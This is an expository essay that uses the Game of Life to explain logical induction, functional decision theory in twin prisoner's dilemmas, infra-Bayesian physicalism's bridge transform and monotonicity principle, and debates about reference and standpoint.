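In an earlier argument in this debate, the agent's observations had probability 1 given the rule and the initial state. That is correct for an ideal reasoner, but an agent that knows both may still not know what it will observe, because it hasn't done the calculation. Ordinary probability theory assigns probability 1 to everything that follows from what an agent knows, so it can't represent an agent that is 3 per cent confident that a certain cell will be live at tick 10¹². Uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows is called logical uncertainty.

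*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a standard for handling that problem, based on a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. On a day when the agent gives a statement a probability of 50 per cent, anyone may buy shares in it from the agent, or sell them to the agent, for 50 cents each.

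Meanwhile, a separate process proves more and more statements. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell each day. To value its holdings, we consider every way of labelling statements true or false that is logically consistent, in a simple sense, with what has been proved so far. The trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings never fall below some fixed limit but rise without limit. The logical induction criterion states:

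*No trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit the market.*

An agent that meets the criterion is a logical inductor. Suppose the machine prints whether *N*(*N* + 1) is even or odd, and the agent keeps selling shares in "it will print 'even'" for 60 cents, for one *N* after another. A trader can buy a share, wait until someone proves the result, collect $1 and buy the next, gaining 40 cents each time and never risking more than 60 cents at once. The trader's profits have no limit. A logical inductor's prices for these statements must therefore approach $1, even when *N* is so large that the machine won't finish for a very long time.

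That is an example of the first guarantee in *Logical Induction* (2016), a longer treatment of the criterion. A logical inductor learns patterns in what is true if an efficient program can write them down, often long before it could check the individual cases. When no efficient program can find a pattern in which statements are true, it learns how often they are true instead. If 3 per cent of a long series of cells are live, and no efficient program can predict which, the probability it assigns to each cell being live approaches 3 per cent.

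A logical inductor also learns accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, without the paradoxes one might expect. Suppose that an agent must choose left or right every day, and chooses left exactly when its price for "I will choose left today" is below 50 cents. At 30 cents the shares would be too cheap, because the agent would choose left and they would be worth $1, while at 70 cents it would choose right and they would be worthless. The logical inductor's price approaches 50 cents. Traders can't exploit the remaining mispricing because the criterion requires their orders to vary smoothly with the price, so they can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents. The agent ends up as unsure of its choice as it would be of a coin toss, which is sensible because it can't foresee what it will do.

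The paper gives an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it is far too slow to use. The guarantees also apply only in the long run, so we can't use them to tell how good the agent's beliefs will be by any particular day. An observer with a fixed amount of memory can at best imitate the method for a while.

The logical induction criterion mentions only proofs, prices and trades, all of which could be patterns of cells. If the proofs come from the standard axioms of set theory, and these are consistent, the agent's probability for the continuum hypothesis converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. A platonist can treat that number as a guess about sets, while a nominalist can treat it as the price of a share that will never pay out, since the axioms neither prove nor refute the hypothesis.

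### Two computers that must agree

Suppose that two identical Life computers sit a billion cells apart, and each must choose to cooperate or defect within a million ticks. They have the same inputs, and neither can affect the other in time. Each receives the following payoff:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its act will cause. Neither computer's choice causally affects the other's, and each gets 1 more by defecting, whichever choice the other makes. So both defect and get 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

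*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) recommends that an agent choose the output of its decision function instead of a single physical act. Suppose two computers running the same function play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if the function outputs "cooperate" and 1 if it outputs "defect", so the agent should cooperate. The paper acknowledges that this result is not new. Evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news, also recommends cooperating, because one's own cooperation is evidence that the twin will cooperate. Functional decision theory is meant to keep this result while ignoring correlations in which the choice is only a symptom of something else.

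The reason for adding a function to the model is clearer in a case without choices. Suppose both computers are working out the ten-thousandth digit of π. Normally, once you know everything about the common cause of two events, learning about one tells you nothing more about the other. But if you haven't done the calculation, you could know every cell of both machines at tick zero and still learn the second machine's answer by looking at the first's. A fact you haven't worked out connects the two answers in your reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the forerunner of functional decision theory, therefore adds such unknown results to the causal diagram and treats an agent's decision as one of them.

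*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) draws a diagram for twins in which arrows run from one decision function to both agents' acts. A causal decision theorist changes only its own act, which cuts the arrow leading into that act and leaves the twin's act the same. A functional decision theorist changes the function, so both acts change.

The similarity can also be partial. Suppose debris has damaged the second computer, so that its output matches the first's only 80 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperation remains better as long as the outputs match more than three quarters of the time. A functional decision theorist defects against an agent that doesn't share its decision function.

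*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives a formula. Let *D* be the agent's decision, D̃ the rule by which the agent makes it, and *U* the payoff. For each possible rule d̃, the agent works out:

E[*U* | do(D̃ = d̃)]

Here "do" means setting the rule to d̃ and following the consequences. In a diagram of only physical causes, this doesn't affect the twin, because the agent's rule doesn't cause the twin's. It affects the twin only if the diagram also includes logical consequences. The paper concludes that functional decision theory needs something like a formal theory of logical causality, meaning a theory of which logical facts depend on which others.

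A physicalist can explain the simplest case without the shared function. Life's rule is the same everywhere, so if two regions of the board start with the same arrangement of cells, the parts that outside influences haven't yet reached will match at every tick. The twins choose alike because they are similar parts of one board. "What this function outputs" then means "what an arrangement like this one leads to", and the unknown fact that links the twins is a fact about cells.

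This restatement becomes harder when the twins have different designs. If one computer uses streams of gliders and the other uses rows of blocks, no cell-by-cell comparison will match them. The physicalist then has to translate between the two and say which translations count. Nominalists can still give their usual reply that a shared description needn't refer to a further object. But the agent has to find such a description before it can reason about its twin, and a list of cells won't provide it.

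Both accounts also have trouble with the option that the agent rejects. If its program in fact outputs "cooperate", then supposing that it outputs "defect" is like supposing that 6 × 7 is 43. The physicalist could instead imagine a designer who hasn't yet chosen which pattern to put in both places. The designer can compare boards with two cooperating machines to boards with two defecting ones, all of which are possible. This gives a clear meaning to the question of which kind of machine it is better to be. It is less clear how the comparison helps a machine that already exists and has a complete copy of its own program, although as far as that machine knows, both outputs are possible until it finishes deciding.

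A reader of Jessica Taylor's *Puzzles for Physicalists* suggested that "what if" questions make sense only when one part of a system asks them about another part. On this view, an AI in Life can sensibly use probabilities and counterfactuals about a separate region of the board, even though the board itself contains only a sequence of states. The reader noted a tension with functional decision theories, because these theories vary the agent's own output, which also appears in distant parts of the board.

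### Finding oneself on the board

An agent also has to connect its observations to a place in the world its theory describes. A Life observer receives a string of ones and zeros, while its theory describes an infinite grid. To test the theory, the observer needs a bridge hypothesis, such as "my input is 1 when the cell at this position is live".

Such a bridge can be longer than Life's 18-bit rule. Picking out one cell in a million-by-million region takes about 40 bits, and the observer must also specify when its sensor takes a reading and how its actions change the board.

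The writer Rob Bensinger treats this as part of a wider problem, naturalised induction, which asks how a reasoner can treat its own computations as processes in the world it is learning about. Standard models of induction don't allow this. A reasoner that uses the universal prior looks for a program that prints its observations, as if a boundary separated it from the world. It doesn't consider that a glider might hit its memory and change how it reasons, or destroy the reasoner and end its observations. A theory of an agent made of cells has to include the cells, the agent's thoughts and a hypothesis about how the two are related.

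A few dozen extra bits may hardly matter to a reasoner with the universal prior, which needs only a limited number of mistakes to learn them. But Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel argue in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that extra bits can be much harder for realistic learners to learn. For example, if an agent gets a reward only after it enters the right *n*-digit password, the time it takes to learn the password grows exponentially with *n*.

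Kosoy and Appel also argue that the boundary gives the observer's sensations too much importance. Their example is that throwing a towel over a camera should not break physics. Similarly, a Life observer might consider the hypothesis that dead cells with six live neighbours will start to come alive once its sensor has read 1 a hundred times in a row. This takes only a few more bits to state than ordinary Life if sensor readings are the basic elements of the observer's theory, but it is an extremely complicated law in terms of cells, because it would have to describe the sensor.

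Another failing they point out is that an agent which takes its own existence for granted can't count it as evidence, so for that agent a theory such as evolution gains no support from explaining how the agent came to exist.

### Hypotheses about physics and programs together

Kosoy and Appel replace the bridge with hypotheses about both the physical world and the results of programs. The agent knows its own program, which it can obtain by Kleene's method, and locates itself by working out where in the world that program runs and on what inputs.

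Their theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, a way of reasoning designed for agents that can't assume that any of their hypotheses is exactly right (AXRP, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, 2022). An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of the single one an ordinary Bayesian agent has. It doesn't regard any of them as likelier than the others, and it chooses the policy with the best result in the worst case. Kosoy thinks that an agent inside its world can never assume that one of its hypotheses is exactly right, because it can't contain a full description of something larger than itself. McCarthy's computer does hold a complete description of its board, but the description is useful only if the computer can work out its consequences, and for most purposes it can't do so in time.

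The construction has these parts:

- A *computational universe* assigns an output to every program under consideration. One of them is correct, and the rest contain mistakes, such as 7 × 9 = 16.
- A *physical state* is a possible state or history of the world, such as the whole history of a Life board.
- A *hypothesis* is a set of joint beliefs about which computational universe is correct and which physical state is actual.

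From a hypothesis, a procedure called the bridge transform works out which programs the world runs. It considers triples (*y*, α, *x*), where *y* is the computational universe, *x* is the physical state, and α is the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. If every member of α gives a program the same output, the world runs that program. A belief about such triples passes if it meets two conditions:

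1. *y* always belongs to α.
2. Suppose we replace each *y* with any other computational universe we like, discard the cases in which the new one lies outside α, and then ignore α. What is left must still be allowed by the original hypothesis.

The second condition expresses the idea that if nothing physical depends on which member of α is correct, swapping one for another can't conflict with the hypothesis.

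Suppose the agent has no idea whether a program outputs 0 or 1, and its hypothesis is that a certain square on the board contains a block exactly when the output is 1. Consider the triple with output 1, a block, and α containing both outputs. Replacing 1 with 0 while keeping the block contradicts the hypothesis, so α must contain only 1, and the world runs the program. If the hypothesis instead puts a block there whatever the output is, the replacement is consistent with it, and the world need not run the program.

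In an intermediate case, a random initial state might produce the block with probability 0.9 if the program's output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for a block and 0.1 for no block, so the probability that the world doesn't run the program can be at most 0.3.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses 7 × 9 to show how broad this idea of running a program is. If the physical facts leave the answer open, then nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or arranged 63 things in a 7-by-9 grid. On a Life board, seven rows of nine blocks would be enough to settle the answer.

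The agent must be uncertain about mathematics. If it were certain of every program's output, it would have to conclude that the world runs every program, because it would have no alternative outputs to consider. In Kosoy's example, the answer to whether the universe is running 2 + 2 would always be yes. This resembles asking what would have happened if arithmetic had been different. The answer to that question depended on what we held fixed, whereas here the hypothesis settles it by specifying in advance which physical states go with which outputs.

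An agent evaluates a policy by supposing that its program follows the policy wherever the world runs that program, which is a form of functional decision theory. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, using causal decision theory would be considerably more complicated because the framework would have to define time and causes. But Kosoy and Appel count an agent's memory as real only if the world also ran the program at every earlier stage of that memory. The agent therefore doesn't have to choose on behalf of copies that formed by chance with false memories, like the short-lived observers on a random Life board.

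Preferences are also about programs. Suppose an agent wants as many gliders in the Game of Life as possible, but its theory of physics describes only quantum fields. Kosoy and Appel let it care about computations that apply Life's rule. A piece of a Life history counts as real if it includes every earlier cell that affects it and the world runs the computations that lead from those cells to the later ones. The agent then looks for the best such piece and assumes the worst about anything the piece leaves undecided. It doesn't matter whether the gliders are on a real board, on a simulated one or in someone's head.

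*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls this view computationalist, because whether something exists depends on whether the universe runs a certain computation. The view differs from the physicalism of *A Philosophical Tautology*, which treats small physical parts as basic, and from Tegmark's view, on which a world exists whether or not anything computes it. When a reader asked what the physical states add, Kosoy answered that it might be possible to reformulate the framework without them. The theory would then describe only facts about computations and which of these facts are physically manifest.

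### Difficulties and later work

The bridge transform can show that the world runs a program, but it can never rule this out. In the example where the block is there whatever the output, a belief in which α contains only 1 also passes both conditions. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a closer look at the world might always reveal small details that depend on further computations.

This puts a strange restriction on what the agent can want. Because it prepares for the worst case, it must allow that any computation it dislikes might be running somewhere, whatever it does, so a wish to prevent a computation can't influence its choices. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations never makes things worse. A selfish agent must therefore treat death as the worst possible outcome and can never count extra copies of itself as harmful, while an agent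 that cares about the world must treat the destruction of everything as the worst outcome.

People can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. When a reader asked how the framework could then model humans, Kosoy replied, "The short answer is, I don't know." The post suggests that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, or that people who prefer death to some lives may give some probability to an afterlife. It also considers accepting the principle. None of these is a very convincing defence, because wanting to prevent suffering doesn't seem to require a mistake about physics or a belief in an afterlife.

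It is also unclear whether there is an objective fact about which programs the world runs. If a hypothesis includes the claim that 7 × 9 = 63, the transform treats this as something that can be inferred from the physical facts, but the hypothesis is only what one agent believes. Kosoy and Appel suggest that when an agent inside the world learns the hypothesis, its memory becomes one of the physical facts, and other agents who know this could agree. They leave a theory of such agreement to future work. The original post also covers only finite sets and doesn't prove that agents of this kind learn well.

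*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction on preferences with a "conservative" bridge transform. This transform starts from the beliefs that leave as much of mathematics open as the hypothesis allows, so it doesn't assume computations that the physical facts don't require. In the example with the unconditional block, the agent no longer believes that the program is running. With the original transform, a more detailed description of the same physics never makes the agent less certain about which programs run. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change and expected that losing this property would harm the agent's ability to learn.

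*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* extends the approach to quantum physics, which the original post left as an open problem, and describes the framework as still somewhat tentative. That seems right, because although the framework is the most exact account so far of how an agent could locate itself without a special bridge, it consists mainly of definitions and has not yet produced a working agent.

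### Can anyone read reference off the grid?

All of this assumes that an agent's internal patterns are about something. In *Puzzles for Physicalists*, Taylor questions whether physics can account for that, starting with phrases such as "my phone" and "the dog over there", whose meaning depends on who uses them. Replacing "over there" with coordinates might not single out one dog, because a large enough universe could contain another Earth with a dog at the same coordinates. Telling the two apart would require longer coordinates, which nobody uses. Taylor compares such phrases to the address 127.0.0.1, which a computer can use to refer to itself even without an internet connection, and concludes that reference always starts from a standpoint. This applies to an observer in Life, who can refer to "the block in front of my sensor" but has no absolute coordinates for it because the grid has no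 marked centre.

One reader replied with a thought experiment about a Game of Life board containing intelligent creatures that communicate, refer to things and make decisions. An observer outside the board could explain all of this by mechanisms built from cells. Some of the creatures might argue that their experience requires fundamental standpoints, free will or qualia, but the observer could see that they were confused. The reader asked why we should think we are any different.

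Taylor answered that someone who runs the board has access only to a grid of live and dead cells at each tick, with no labels for agents or references. To find agents and references, we have to start with concepts we already know from using them, propose ways to match those concepts to patterns of cells, and judge how well each proposal fits. Taylor also accepted the symmetry that the reader wanted. We treat our own standpoint as special because our data come through our senses, and the creatures would treat theirs as special for the same reason. A joint theory could describe both standpoints without favouring either.

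Another reader thought the question itself was misleading. In this reader's view, words have no built-in connection to things, and a sentence refers to something only because a speaker uses it to guide a listener whose reactions the speaker models. A creature in Life would refer to a block by sending signals that it expects to direct another creature to the block. Taylor replied that communication raises the same puzzles, because which messages are useful also depends on a standpoint. The reader's approach does make the task easier, since an outsider can test whether the signals reliably lead other creatures to the block.

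Even gliders take some work to find. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a thought experiment in which scientists with two sensors on a board notice that a certain pattern of readings occurs surprisingly often. They train a model to predict the readings. The model might fill a grid at random, with 10 per cent of the cells live, simulate it for 1,000 ticks and output what the sensors would detect. It would then produce gliders and predict their effects, but no part of it would be labelled "glider", so the scientists would still have to find the structure that explains the pattern.

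Counting adds a further step. *Mixed Reference* considers the claim that there are six apples on a table. We first identify physical things as the cause of what we see, then classify them as apples, although no particle is an apple. To get the number six, we also need logic. An observer in Life would similarly go from sensor readings to a region of the board, from live cells to blocks, and from blocks to a number.

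The reader and Taylor disagree less than they seem to, because "read off the grid" can mean two things. It can mean that if two boards match cell for cell, their creatures refer to the same things within them. This doesn't require anything on the board besides cells, and the reader has a good case for it, at least for creatures whose words get their meaning from how they use them. It can also mean that someone could get the concept of reference from the cells alone, which concerns what an interpreter needs to know. Taylor is right that the grid doesn't supply that concept.

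In a follow-up, *The Absurdity of Un-referenceable Entities*, Taylor considered the reply that the world might contain things nobody can refer to, so limits on reference are not limits on the world. Taylor thinks this is absurd, because the phrase "things nobody can refer to" is itself an attempt to refer to them. A commenter pointed out that we can consistently imagine an agent that can't refer to something we can. Taylor agreed, and said the absurdity arises only when speakers apply the claim to themselves.

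McCarthy's observer in a simulated world can't detect the Life cells that run its world, and may never form the concept of one. But it can still speak of "whatever runs my world, if anything does", and that phrase refers to our Life board, though the observer knows nothing else about it.
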